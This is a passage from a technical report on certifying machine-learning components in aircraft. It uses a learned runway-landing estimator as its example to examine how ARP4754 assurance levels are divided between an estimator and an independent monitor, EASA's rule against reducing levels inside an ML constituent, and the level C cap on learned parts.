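|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Full level for every member | Full level for every item |
| Yes | No | Divided | Full level for the common items |
| No | Yes | Full level for every member | Divided |
| Yes | Yes | Divided | Divided, subject to a check of the combinations |

The check in the last row is necessary because a requirements error in one member can combine with a coding error in the other. Suppose a catastrophic condition has two members. The team gives the first an FDAL of A and an IDAL of C, and the second an FDAL of C and an IDAL of A. Both the FDALs and the IDALs pair A with C, which is allowed. But a coding error in the first member (IDAL C) together with a requirements error in the second (FDAL C) would cause the catastrophe. C with C is not allowed, so the team has to raise one of the levels.

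Two other things that engineers call independence do not justify a lower assurance level. Physical separation, such as putting two computers in different bays, protects against a fire but not against an error that both computers contain. Balashova lists having different people develop and verify a part among the recommendations for the higher levels, but this does not stop two parts from sharing a mistake.

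The applicant has to substantiate any claim of independence and look for common causes that would defeat it. Beland also wants engineers to recheck the claim after assigning levels to the items, in case the chosen designs have introduced a shared weakness between functions that had looked independent.

### The permitted pairs for the landing system

Suppose the manufacturer groups the trained network and the software that converts its output into a deviation from the approach path as one part, the estimator. The monitor, a conventional program, calculates the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and compares it with the surveyed position of the runway. If the estimator's result differs from the monitor's by more than a set limit, the monitor removes the guidance from the displays and autopilot and sounds an alert.

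Misleading guidance now occurs only if the estimator is wrong and the monitor misses the error, so the two form a two-member failure set. If the manufacturer can establish both kinds of independence, the catastrophic row permits six of the 25 possible pairs of levels.

| Estimator (learned) | Monitor (conventional) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | Minimum under option 1 |
| C | A | Minimum under option 1 |
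| B | B | Minimum under option 2 |
| A | B | Above the minimum |
| B | A | Above the minimum |
| A | A | Above the minimum |

Under ARP4754, pairing level B with level C is not enough, nor is any pair that includes D or E. These limits apply to any two members. The next section covers EASA's further limits for learned parts, including its rule against reducing the level inside the ML constituent.

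The manufacturer then has to check which failures each part can cause alone. A false alarm from the monitor removes good guidance and sounds the alert. The FHA classified this announced loss as major, so level C is still enough. However, the monitor controls both the guidance and the alert, so an error in its program could remove the guidance without sounding the alert. The monitor alone would then have caused an unannounced loss, which is hazardous. It therefore needs at least level B, and the manufacturer can no longer assign level A to the estimator and level C to the monitor.

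The manufacturer could restore it with a small design change, moving the alert into a separate, independent unit that sounds whenever guidance disappears for any reason. An unannounced loss would then require two members to go wrong, and the hazardous row allows level C for both. The alert unit would need level C anyway if the loss of an alert counts as major, as the FAA presumes.

The estimator needs the same check. Suppose the monitor takes two seconds to confirm that the estimator is wrong. The aircraft descends about 24 feet in that time and may drift sideways. If the error begins at 150 feet, the crew can still climb away, but if it begins at 40 feet, they receive the alert at about 16 feet, possibly off the centreline. If the FHA team classifies that situation as hazardous, an estimator error can cause a hazardous condition even when the monitor works as designed. The estimator then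 needs level B, which rules out the combination the manufacturer probably wanted most, with the learned part at C and the monitor at A.

The division also applies only to the parts that the monitor checks. If separate software draws the guidance on the display after the monitor has approved it, an error in that software can mislead the crew even if the estimator and the monitor both work correctly. That software is therefore a single-member set and needs level A. Any processor design that the estimator and the monitor share also needs level A, because a design error in it could corrupt the estimate and disable the check at the same time.

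Beland also notes that if one member is available far more of the time than the other, it should generally get the higher level. A level A monitor would be a poor justification for assigning level C to the estimator if satellite reception were often too weak for the monitor to run, unless the system withheld guidance whenever that happened. For systems that protect against outside threats such as windshear or fire, Beland says the level may depend on how probable the threat is. The manufacturer could not use this allowance to argue that crews will rarely need the guidance in haze, because it does not cover planned operations, such as Beland's example of automatic landing.

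Dividing the level may not save any work. If both parts were conventional software, they would have to meet a total of 133 DO-178C objectives for A with C (71 + 62) or 138 for B with B (69 + 69), compared with 71 for a single level A program. According to Sorokos, 30 objectives require independent checking at level A, 18 at level B and 5 at level C, so the two pairs are almost equal on this count too, at 35 and 36. These totals ignore the size of each program, and a small monitor could be much cheaper to develop than a large estimator.

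The stronger reason to divide the level is that one part may be unable to reach it. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) gives this reason for a similar procedure in the car industry, where it may be impossible to develop a complex element with the rigour a high level requires.

### Whether two parts at level B can replace one at level A

Suppose the manufacturer chooses level B for both parts. Neither would be acceptable alone, so the case for accepting them together needs several premises.

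1. Misleading guidance reaches the crew only if the estimator makes an error and the monitor misses that particular error.
2. Development at level B makes such errors unlikely in each part, although the search for them is less thorough than at level A.
3. The two parts are independent, so an error in one does not make a matching error in the other more likely, and the conditions that trigger one do not tend to trigger the other.
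4. Whatever the two parts have in common, including the requirements for the whole function and the integration work, receives level A.

The conclusion is that the pair protects the aircraft about as well as a single part at level A would.

The obvious objection is that levels are not quantities, so an A cannot be calculated from two Bs. If each level B part had a known probability *p* of containing a dangerous error, and the parts were independent, the probability that both did would be *p*². But assigning a part level B does not give a value for *p*. Beland listed improper links between probabilities and levels among the problems the drafting group set out to fix. He ended his talk with a joke about "DALgebra", in which A = B × B and B = C × C, so that repeated substitution turns several low levels into an A.

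The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, divides levels in a way that is closer to real arithmetic. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A, the lowest, to D, the highest, with QM (ordinary quality management) below them. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* lists the permitted divisions. An ASIL D requirement can be split into C and A, or B and B; C can be split into B and A; and B can be split into A and A. Any level can also be paired with QM, so a part developed to ASIL D can have a partner with no ASIL. If QM counts as 0 and ASILs A to D as 1 to 4, each pair adds up to the original level. Aviation's levels do not add up this way. If its levels A, B and C count as 4, 3 and 2, a catastrophic condition requires 4, but A with C and B with B both total 6.

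Defenders of the aviation rules can reply that the table records a judgement about which combinations are acceptable, which Beland called a "delicate consensus", and was never meant as a sum. The minimum levels, the requirement to stay in the same row and the level A integration work all prevent the kind of substitution his joke describes. He also preferred to speak of assigning levels rather than reducing them.

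By monitoring the first part, the second can also keep an error in it from affecting the aircraft, even if nobody knew about the error. More rigorous development of the first part only reduces the number of errors. The Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, by specialists from the Brazilian, European, American and Canadian authorities, traces how an error leads to harm. A development error produces a fault only under certain conditions, which the developers probably did not anticipate. The fault may then cause a failure, but monitoring, voting or limits on the output can still keep the failure from affecting the aircraft.

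The authorities have argued repeatedly over whether development assurance alone is enough for catastrophic conditions, or whether the design should also tolerate errors. Beland's table permits a single member at level A, the highest level, but according to a note, the applicant may have to show the authorities that its development work is rigorous enough on its own. A pair of parts can therefore be more convincing than one part at level A.

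The reply answers the charge of bad arithmetic, but it does not show that two parts at level B are as safe as one at level A. That comparison is a matter of engineering judgement and depends most on whether the parts fail independently. A later section covers the evidence on whether redundant parts do.

Assigning levels A and C also gives more protection than assigning level B to both parts if the estimator and monitor turn out not to be independent. When both have level B, an error they share can cause a catastrophe after passing only level B scrutiny. With A and C, the same error must have passed level A scrutiny in one of the parts. The standard requires independence for both options, but a manufacturer that doubts its claim of independence has good reason to prefer A with C.

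## The machine-learning constituent and the rule against lowering levels inside it

In the landing example, the estimator consists of a trained network and the conventional software that turns its output into a deviation from the approach path. Under EASA's guidance, such a group is an ML constituent, and EASA does not accept a reduced assurance level for any item inside it. The manufacturer therefore has to decide exactly which items belong to the constituent, and above all whether the monitor does.

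### Two definitions of the constituent

EASA describes an AI-based system as a set of subsystems, at least one of which is AI-based. An AI-based subsystem contains at least one ML constituent, which is a bounded collection of hardware or software items that together support one function of the subsystem. At least one item must contain a trained model. The others are conventional items that prepare the model's input and process its output.

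In the landing system, one item might correct and resize the camera images, a second might run the network, and a third might use the runway corners marked by the network to calculate the deviation. Only the second item contains anything learned. The other two belong to the constituent because the network cannot function without them.

The joint SAE and EUROCAE group defines the constituent in much the same way in its draft standard. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, defines it as a bounded set of one or more models, together with the data processing they need to run, that counts as a single entity for assurance. It is also where developers switch from conventional system development to the process for learned parts. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and gives a target date of 31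 December 2026, half a year later than the group planned in August 2025.

The draft allows a smaller constituent than Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper does. In both, a constituent may contain several items, but in the draft it may also be only part of one item. Suppose the manufacturer compiles the network, the image software and the geometry into a single program that also keeps a maintenance log. The constituent is then everything in the program except the log. The log would still ordinarily need the same level as the network, because the level belongs to the item as a whole.

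EASA may be moving towards the more flexible definition. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the proposed Issue 3, describes a constituent that can contain part of a component or a cluster of components, and that looks like an ordinary item from the outside.

### The least that the rule requires

For airborne systems, EASA lets applicants allocate levels with ED-79B/ARP4754B and ARP4761 "with adaptation", and wants them to carry the allocation down to the ML constituent. It will initially accept nothing above level C inside a constituent, a cap discussed in "The highest assurance level a learned component may carry". It also states that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". If a subsystem has several constituents, the safety analysis may give them different levels.

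The rule means at least that every item in a constituent has the constituent's level. If the landing constituent has level C, so do the image software, the network and the geometry software. In a conventional system, engineers could sometimes give the image software level D because an independent check would catch its errors. The rule forbids this inside a constituent, even though the image software has no machine-learned parts.

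EASA presents the rule as provisional and intends to revisit it after gaining experience with the techniques. There is also a technical argument for it, which is that the network and the image software are closely coupled. Developers train the network on images that have already passed through some version of that software. If the software darkens one edge of every image, the network learns from darkened images and its behaviour reflects the mistake. If only the flight version darkens the edge, the network receives images unlike any it trained on, and testing the two items separately may not reveal the problem. ARP4754 requires items to be independent before developers divide a level between them, and items this closely coupled are unlikely to meet that requirement.

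### A narrow and a broad reading

The wording leaves open what counts as a reduction, because it does not specify the level from which the reduction starts.

On a narrow reading, the rule against lowering levels applies only once the machine-learning constituent has its own level. The manufacturer first allocates levels under ARP4754, taking account of everything outside the constituent, so an independent monitor can lower the constituent's level from A to C. The rule then keeps every item inside the constituent at C.

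On a broad reading, the rule forbids giving an item inside a constituent a lower level than the function needs. The network is such an item, so it could not be given level C when the function needs level A, wherever the monitor is. Any learned part of a level A function would therefore need level A.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* appears to take the broad reading. It reports that EASA gives no credit "simply because an ML component is a subset of a larger system", and that applicants may not assume a lower criticality for the ML component. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, wrote the paper for the European Rotorcraft Forum.

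The passage is weaker evidence for the stricter reading than it looks. ARP4754 gives credit when another, independent part would also have to go wrong, not simply because a part belongs to a larger system, and Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention the case of independent parts here. They also want the learned element to receive the "full rigor of its assigned level", which a supporter of the narrow reading would accept, since the dispute is about how the applicant arrives at that level. They may have been paraphrasing the rule loosely, but if three industry engineers can come away with the stricter impression, other readers (including some at certification authorities) probably will too.

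EASA's wording supports the broad reading in two ways. Taken literally, "items within AI/ML constituents" includes the network, and a level C network in a level A function has a lower level than the function. The phrase "with adaptation" also allows EASA to withdraw some of ARP4754's options for learned parts.

More of the evidence suggests that the architecture can lower the level assigned to a constituent as a whole. EASA could have ruled out all relief for learned parts by barring reductions for constituents. Instead, it asked applicants to allocate levels down to the constituent and then barred reductions for the items within it. It also has applicants sketch an architecture before they allocate levels and derive independence requirements to support it, which is the usual order of work when the architecture affects the levels. If the architecture could not affect the learned part's level,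 it would be rather misleading to point applicants to ARP4754B without saying so.

The permission to give different constituents different levels is consistent with the broad reading, because two constituents may serve functions of different severity. For example, a network that locates the runway would have a different level from one that suggests a radio frequency, even if neither level had been reduced. But EASA places the permission directly after the rule and introduces it with "however", which suggests an exception to the rule. Differences in severity would need no exception, so the placement and wording modestly favour the narrow reading.

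More recently, in its paper for the 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA similarly called for assurance effort to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI-based system. An aircraft relies less on an estimator if an independent monitor would catch the estimator's errors. However, EASA presents this matching of effort to risk and reliance as a general principle and does not apply it to assurance levels in that paper.

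The draft standard is ambiguous on this point. SAE International and EUROCAE explain that a functional hazard assessment (FHA) is still necessary, and that applicants cannot use the standard if the outcome is higher than "IDAL C/AL3/SWAL2". An FHA results in severities, so on a literal reading any function with a hazardous or catastrophic failure condition would be out of scope, regardless of the architecture around the learned part. But an IDAL is the level of an item, and engineers know it only after they have considered the architecture. Because the sentence combines classifying severity with assigning item levels, either side could cite it.

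On balance, the narrow reading fits Issue 2 better, but it is still an inference. EASA nowhere promises that a monitor outside the constituent will lower the constituent's level, and Issue 2 is not binding. A manufacturer whose design depends on the narrow reading would be wise to get EASA's agreement before freezing the architecture. This is usually done through a Certification Review Item, a document that settles a question for one certification project. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA has already used these for early AI applications.

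The proposed Issue 3 may add another way to lower a level. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, an AI function that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its level reduced by one. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the level below a set floor, and an EASA governance board would judge each case. The justification would be the function's safety benefit, which is a very different argument from saying that a monitor will catch its errors. EASA took comments on the proposal until 12 August 2026.

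### Moving the monitor across the boundary

The two readings give different results for the landing system, and the results also depend on the monitor's position. For simplicity, this comparison assumes that the estimator and the monitor have both kinds of independence and that a separate unit sounds the alert. It also assumes that the monitor reacts fast enough that an estimator error it catches leads, at worst, to an announced loss of guidance, which is classified as major. Under these assumptions, the estimator needs level C when judged only by its own effects.

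If the manufacturer includes everything in the constituent (the image software, the network, the geometry software and the monitor), an error inside it can produce misleading guidance, which is catastrophic. The constituent is therefore a single-member failure set and needs level A. Under the rule against reduction, every item in it also needs level A, including the routine that resizes images. The readings give the same result, which EASA would not accept because level A is above the cap.

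If the manufacturer leaves the monitor outside the constituent, the two form a two-member failure set. On the narrow reading, the manufacturer can use ARP4754's options to assign level C to the constituent and level A to the monitor. The image software, the network and the geometry software all get level C, which EASA accepts, and the integration of the whole function stays at level A. On the broad reading, the constituent needs level A despite the monitor, and EASA rejects the design.

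The table gives the lowest level for the learned part, first for the real example and then for two milder versions of it.

| Severity of misleading guidance | Monitor inside the constituent | Monitor outside, narrow reading | Monitor outside, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | C, with the monitor at A | A |
| Hazardous | B | C, with the monitor at C | B |
| Major | C | D, with the monitor at D | C |

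(The last row assumes that an announced loss would be no worse than minor in that version.)

While the cap lasts, the broad reading rules out machine learning for every hazardous or catastrophic function of this kind, however good the monitor is. The narrow reading still allows it for some of these functions.

When the monitor is inside the constituent, the cap alone would rule out the catastrophic version, because every pair of levels that ARP4754 permits there includes an A or a B, and EASA's cap covers the conventional items in a constituent as well as the learned ones. For the hazardous version, two independent members at level C would satisfy both ARP4754 and the cap. The rule against reduction forbids this pair inside one constituent, because the constituent needs level B and each item must match it.

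A monitor inside the machine-learning constituent can help to meet a numerical target, but it does not justify a lower assurance level within the constituent. EASA expects applicants to analyse how post-processing changes the model's failure probabilities, and notes that post-processing usually improves performance or reduces the effect of the model's failures.

Some monitoring still belongs inside the constituent. EASA lists monitoring of the operational design domain, and detection of inputs unlike the data the constituent was designed for, among the minimum requirements that applicants should capture. The landing system would probably have two monitors. One inside the constituent would detect images outside the domain, such as a runway under heavy snow. The other, outside the constituent, would compare the estimated position with satellite navigation, and only this monitor could allow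 a lower assurance level for the constituent.

### Whether an applicant can choose a convenient boundary

The manufacturer could draw the boundary in the landing system either way without changing any code. It would be strange if redrawing it lowered the network's level from A to C, and a sceptical regulator might suspect that the applicant had chosen the boundary to get the lower level.

The applicant has some choice over where to draw the constituent's boundary. EASA has the applicant break the system's functions down and allocate them to subsystems, constituents and items "in line with the architecture choices". But leaving the monitor outside the constituent does not lower any level by itself. It only allows the applicant to use ARP4754's options for reducing levels, and the applicant must then show that the architecture supports the reduction, as it would for two conventional parts.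 A badly drawn boundary can rule out a reduction that the architecture would support.

Suppose the team that develops the estimator adds a few lines of code to the same program to check that the four corners form a plausible runway shape. The manufacturer then defines this code as outside the constituent, calls it a monitor, develops it to level A and asks for level C for the network.

The definitions alone might not stop this. The network can mark corners without the check, so the manufacturer could argue that the check is not part of the processing the model needs. The argument still fails because the manufacturer cannot claim item development independence when the check and the network are parts of one item, with one development process and one level. Drawing a narrow boundary around only part of an item, as the draft standard allows, does not change that.

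The check would be too weak even if it ran on a separate computer. From some angles, a taxiway has a plausible runway shape, and a network might mistake it for a runway. The check would not catch this mistake, so the network's error alone would give the crew misleading guidance. The network is therefore a single-member failure set for that error and needs level A.

Leaving the image software outside the constituent would also not let the manufacturer give it level D. Both definitions count necessary input processing as part of the constituent, so the exclusion would be hard to defend. Even if it were accepted, an error in the image software that the monitor misses can mislead the crew in the same way as an error in the network. With the monitor at level A, the image software would still need at least level C for the catastrophic condition.

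Splitting the learned part is a more serious possibility. The manufacturer could train one network on visible-light images and another on infrared images, treat them as separate constituents and withhold guidance whenever they disagree. On the narrow reading, two constituents at level C could then support a function whose failure is hazardous, but not one whose failure is catastrophic. The manufacturer would have to show that the two networks do not make the same mistakes, which is difficult and has its own literature.

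EASA also gives reviewers several places to examine the boundary. The applicant describes and validates a preliminary architecture for the constituent, which the safety assessment uses as a reference. If development produces new requirements, the applicant has to pass them back to the safety team. At the end, the applicant verifies the independence requirements, for example by checking whether the errors of supposedly independent items are uncorrelated. These steps make it difficult to redraw the boundary unnoticed late in a project. There is still no mechanical test for a borderline case, such as a filter that both smooths the estimate and rejects implausible values, so the manufacturer and EASA would have to argue it out.

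### How the level selects the learning assurance objectives

Once the constituent has an assurance level, the developer can look up how much evidence that level calls for in Chapter D of EASA's concept paper, which has a table of objectives with a column for each level. The table shows whether the applicant should satisfy an objective with independence, should satisfy it, or may decide whether to satisfy it. "Independence" here means independent checkers, as in DO-178C, not independent channels.

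The relevant assurance level is that of the item containing the model. The AI level also matters, because some objectives apply only when the user and the system share decisions closely.

Some objectives apply at every assurance level. Under LM-09, for example, the applicant evaluates the trained model on a test data set that the developers keep separate from the training data. For the landing network, this means measuring how accurately it locates runways in the test images.

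LM-04 is more demanding. It calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. To take invented figures, if the landing network misplaced the runway in 1% of the development images, the developer might have to show, with stated confidence, that it would do so in no more than 1.5% of new images from its operational design domain. EASA expects such bounds at level C but appears to leave them to the applicant's discretion at level D. Its treatment of unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, supports this interpretation. EASA will initially accept unsupervised learning only at level D, because the methods for meeting objectives such as LM-04 are too immature.

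The same seems to hold for DM-08, under which the applicant confirms that the operational design domain and the data sets are appropriate. At level C, the landing team would have to check, among other things, that its definition of "haze" matches the haze at the airports concerned and that the images cover it. At level D, these checks would apparently be optional. As with DO-178C, level D requires much less work than level C, so the choice between the narrow and broad readings also affects the amount of work needed for learned functions whose failure is only major.

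EASA's objectives for monitoring during operation follow a similar pattern. Under EXP-05, the AI-based system should be able to check that its inputs are within the range and distribution for which the constituent's performance is guaranteed. This objective also appears to be discretionary at level D. A manufacturer could not use that discretion to remove a monitor that had justified level D, because the monitor would already be a safety requirement from the system's assessment.

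In the joint draft from SAE International and EUROCAE, the effect on system safety also determines which development objectives apply and which documents the developer must produce.

Under EASA's guidance, an applicant who cannot fully meet the objectives for the assigned level because evidence on explainability or learning assurance is incomplete considers whether an additional layer of protection is necessary to deal with the remaining risk. For instance, if the landing team could not produce a tight enough generalisation bound, it might restrict the system to airports where it had tested the network thoroughly. The constituent would stay at level C, and the restriction would compensate only for the missing evidence. EASA does not allow such a layer to make up for gaps in the safety assessment, so the team could not use it to excuse a missing failure condition or an unsupported claim that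 the monitor is independent.

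## The highest assurance level a learned component may carry

Level C is the highest level EASA will accept for a learned part of an aircraft, and the draft standard from SAE and EUROCAE has the same limit. The learned estimator in the landing example is at this limit if an independent monitor brings it down to level C.

### What EASA and the draft standard allow

In Issue 2 of its concept paper (March 2024), EASA says it will initially accept supervised learning only in constituents that contain no item at IDAL A or B, SWAL 1 or 2, or AL 1, 2 or 3. It will accept unsupervised learning only at IDAL D, SWAL 4 or AL 5.

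ALs and SWALs are assurance levels for air traffic management systems, and level 1 is the most rigorous on both scales. EUROCAE defines ALs in ED-109 (DO-278 in the United States) and SWALs in ED-153.

The seventh draft of the joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, covers non-adaptive (offline) supervised learning up to DAL C, AL 3 and SWAL 2. It does not cover unsupervised learning at any level. The draft applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems. SAE International and EUROCAE presented it to the FAA in August 2025.

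EASA's table of objectives lines up the three scales, so the limits can be compared directly.

| Airborne level | AL | SWAL | EASA, supervised | EASA, unsupervised | Draft standard, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | No | No | No |
| B | 2 | None | No | No | No |
| C | 3 | 2 | Airborne systems only | No | Yes |
| None | 4 | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | 5 | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

EASA and the draft standard both allow learned components up to level C in aircraft. For air traffic systems, the draft standard allows them up to AL 3 and SWAL 2, but EASA's limit is one level lower, even though EASA treats AL 3 and SWAL 2 as equivalent to level C when it assigns objectives.

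Suppose controllers use a tool that warns them of conflicts based on a network's predictions of how fast aircraft will climb. If the safety assessment calls for SWAL 2, the developer could meet every applicable objective in the draft standard and still have a system that EASA would not accept under Issue 2. The same developer could build a level C network for a cockpit without this problem.

The difference seems unlikely to be a numbering error, because EASA repeats the limit in three places and its two air traffic limits match, with AL 3 and SWAL 2 in the same row. To exclude only the equivalents of levels A and B, EASA would have had to list AL 1, AL 2 and SWAL 1. It gives no reason for being stricter with air traffic systems, and its reasons for having limits apply equally to both fields. EASA plans to draw on the joint standard for its own means of compliance, so it will eventually have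 to raise its air traffic limit or accept the standard with a restriction.

### The FAA's incremental approach

The FAA also wants to introduce AI in less critical uses first, but the principles in its 2024 roadmap do not set a maximum assurance level. In slides on the roadmap, the FAA (2024) describes gaining experience at low criticality before moving towards high criticality along the "safety continuum". This term refers to the idea that the public expects more safety from some kinds of flying than from others.

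Scheduled passenger flights are at the strict end of the continuum, and experimental flights and drones are at the lenient end. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA as saying that developers can gain experience with AI in experimental aircraft without providing the assurance an airliner would need. The agency also considers small uncrewed aircraft ideal for gaining early experience, which it would use to revise the roadmap.

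This approach can give developers a different kind of experience than EASA's limit does. A network that steers a small drone around obstacles performs a function that would be critical on an airliner, but a mistake endangers far fewer people. The developer learns how the network handles the difficult task. Under a limit of level C, an airliner manufacturer learns mostly from functions whose failure is less serious or that conventional equipment protects. Experience with the drone also has limits, because a drone flies lower and slower than an airliner, often with different sensors, and its operational design domain may have little in common with the airliner's.

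AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) gives pilot aids that reduce workload and crew sizes as an example of the lower-risk applications the FAA would start with. Reducing workload fits that description better than reducing crew size. If an aid allows an airline to fly with one fewer pilot, there is one fewer person to catch the aid's errors, and the functional hazard assessment (FHA) may have to classify some of the aid's failures as more severe.

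The FAA wants to use existing regulations as far as possible, but accepts that online learning may need new ones, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification. For offline learning, applicants still have to show development assurance for the item, the system and the aircraft. The FAA has begun to settle the details in individual projects, including a first agreed means of compliance (see "Levels assigned in published projects").

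### Why regulators limit the level

EASA limits the assurance level partly because there is little operating experience with systems developed under its guidance. The other reason is that some demanding objectives at the highest levels lack a means of compliance, which is a way of meeting an objective that the regulator accepts. EASA's table already has columns for levels A and B, so it has considered how the objectives would apply there.

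A comparison with conventional software shows why such methods are hard to supply. Above level C, DO-178C requires, among other things, that tests exercise the code more thoroughly. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Each step makes testers exercise parts of the program that they might otherwise have missed.

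These steps achieve almost nothing for a neural network. The program multiplies and adds in the same way for every image and contains very few decision points. A handful of test images might satisfy the level A coverage criteria for that code, but they would reveal almost nothing about whether the network can find a runway in snow. A learned component at level A would need some other kind of work that finds errors level C work misses. This could be tighter generalisation bounds, or mathematical proof that the output stays within set limits over a range of inputs. The regulator would then have to decide how much of this evidence is enough.

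The problem extends beyond Europe. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

The lack of operating experience is a separate reason for a limit. If the process has an unnoticed weakness, it is better to discover it in a function whose failure reduces safety margins than in one whose failure kills people. SAE and EUROCAE justify the limit in their draft in much the same way, saying it is meant to keep the unknowns of a new technology from putting the whole product at risk. They exclude online learning for similar reasons.

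A published limit also helps applicants plan. Without one, a manufacturer could spend years developing a level A network before learning that EASA had no way to approve it. EASA wrote the concept paper partly to show applicants early what it might expect of them.

The limit may also rule out few uses in the short term. In its paper for the 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA predicts that near-term uses will be incremental, such as systems that support human decisions or find patterns in large data sets. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a cockpit system that helps crews organise information and compare options, which was one of ten finalists in a competition EASA held in September. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that the pilot still makes the decisions. Such a system could still need a high assurance level, but it is probably easier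 to keep at level C than one that steers the aircraft.

### Objections to the limit

The limit most restricts some of the functions where machine learning would be most useful. Bezzecchi and colleagues give perception in poor visibility as an example of a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. Pilots who can see little need more help and are less able to notice when it is wrong, so many functions of this kind will have hazardous or catastrophic failure conditions.

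Independent equipment can get around the limit if EASA allows it to lower the constituent's level. This works for the landing system because satellite navigation offers a second way to find the runway. It works less well for a network that detects people or vehicles on the runway, since no map shows them. If another sensor and a conventional program could detect them reliably, the manufacturer might not need the network.

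Another objection is that experience at level C may not justify moving to level A. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 3 million flight hours annually. At that rate, an error that occurs once in 100,000 hours would appear about 30 times a year and be hard to miss, while one that occurs once in a billion hours would take more than 300 years on average to appear. A clean record at level C therefore does little to rule out the rare errors that matter when a function's failure would be catastrophic.

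Investigators can still use experience in service to test the process. When a network makes an unexpected mistake, they can ask which activity should have prevented it. They might find that the developers left a type of runway lighting out of the operational design domain, or that two people labelled the same feature differently. If every mistake has a cause that the process should have caught, that is evidence against the process, even if nobody was hurt.

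The missing means of compliance depend on research and on agreement about what counts as sufficient evidence, so flying more hours will not produce them. EASA promises to revisit the limit once it has gained experience with the techniques, but it sets no date, number of flight hours or technical test for doing so. An applicant therefore cannot tell what evidence would persuade EASA to accept level B, which is a more serious weakness than the limit itself.

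The limit also treats very different models alike. Imagine a small network with two inputs, each of which can take 256 values. There are only 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer could check them all in a few seconds. Uncertainty about how the network generalises would disappear, because there would be no untested inputs. The wording of Issue 2 would still keep it at level C, along with a vision network that has millions of parameters. (The developer could store the 65,536 outputs in a table and discard the network, which suggests that the learning was never the problem.)

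Few useful networks are that small, but surrogate models raise a similar question. A surrogate model is trained to imitate an existing calculation, usually because the original is too slow or takes too much memory. The developer can run the original to find the right answer for any input, whereas a runway detector depends on people to label its images. Under EASA's separate objectives for surrogates, the applicant records the accuracy of the original model and deals with any uncertainty that the imitation adds. EASA does not give surrogates a higher limit, though there is a good case for one, at least where the original calculation is well assured.

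A related complaint is that an assurance level describes how the developer worked, not the finished model that the aircraft carries. Two teams could follow the same process and produce networks of very different quality. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes the draft as a "process standard".

SAE and EUROCAE describe their approach as performance-based, with safety depending on whether the finished model reaches set thresholds and on how much error is acceptable. They also treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. A vision network will almost certainly get some images wrong, so these positions are compatible only if "correct" means reaching the threshold. Performance does not affect the limit on assurance level, so a network that made a hundredth of the permitted errors would still be out of scope above level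 C.

A performance test should not replace the process, though, because a score on a set of test images is useful only if the images resemble what the aircraft will encounter and the developers have not used them in training. The evidence for both conditions comes from the process. A better score can strengthen the case for a higher level, but it cannot make up for poor records of where the images came from.

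The last objection is that a limit based on failures doesn't account for accidents the system might prevent. A runway detector that is occasionally wrong may still be safer than a tired pilot looking into haze. EASA acknowledges in its 2026 conference paper that some AI applications have a demonstrable safety benefit, and that conventional methods may be unable to achieve some of these improvements. This objection is strongest where the learned function adds a warning and leaves the existing protection intact. If the function replaces that protection, the comparison has to include the new accidents it could cause, which are hard to count in advance.

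### Where the documents stand in December 2026

SAE and EUROCAE set up their joint committee in 2019. Members submitted about 1,800 comments on the draft in the SAE ballot that ended in April 2025. EUROCAE held its own consultation from 1 August 2025 to mid-September. The committee then planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June, but by late October EUROCAE had moved the target to 31 December.

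The committee has moved the target date for its report on use cases from the second quarter of 2026 to 30 June 2027. Even if the standard appears on time, its first users may have to wait about six months for this report, which illustrates how to apply the standard. A report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, has the same target date. The committee intends to cover more techniques of this kind in a second issue of the standard, but has not announced any plan to go above level C.

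EASA has two proposals of its own in progress. One, NPA 2025-07 (November 2025), responds to the section of the EU's AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. Its general specifications cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. EASA's public summary does not mention maximum assurance levels or reductions.

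The other proposal is Issue 3 of the concept paper, which EASA released on 3 June 2026 and was still offering only as a proposed issue on 5 December. EASA's announcement describes it as the last concept paper planned under the current AI roadmap. Its additions include symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. The announcement does not mention assurance levels either. Until EASA adopts different limits, those in Issue 2 are the safest basis for planning a project.

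Adding Level 3 systems, whose human users are remote or absent, makes the limit more important. With these systems, an applicant can rely much less on a crew to notice a failure and reduce its effects, so more failures are likely to be hazardous or catastrophic. If the final version keeps learned parts at level C, most of the protection in an aircraft with a Level 3 system will have to come from conventional equipment.

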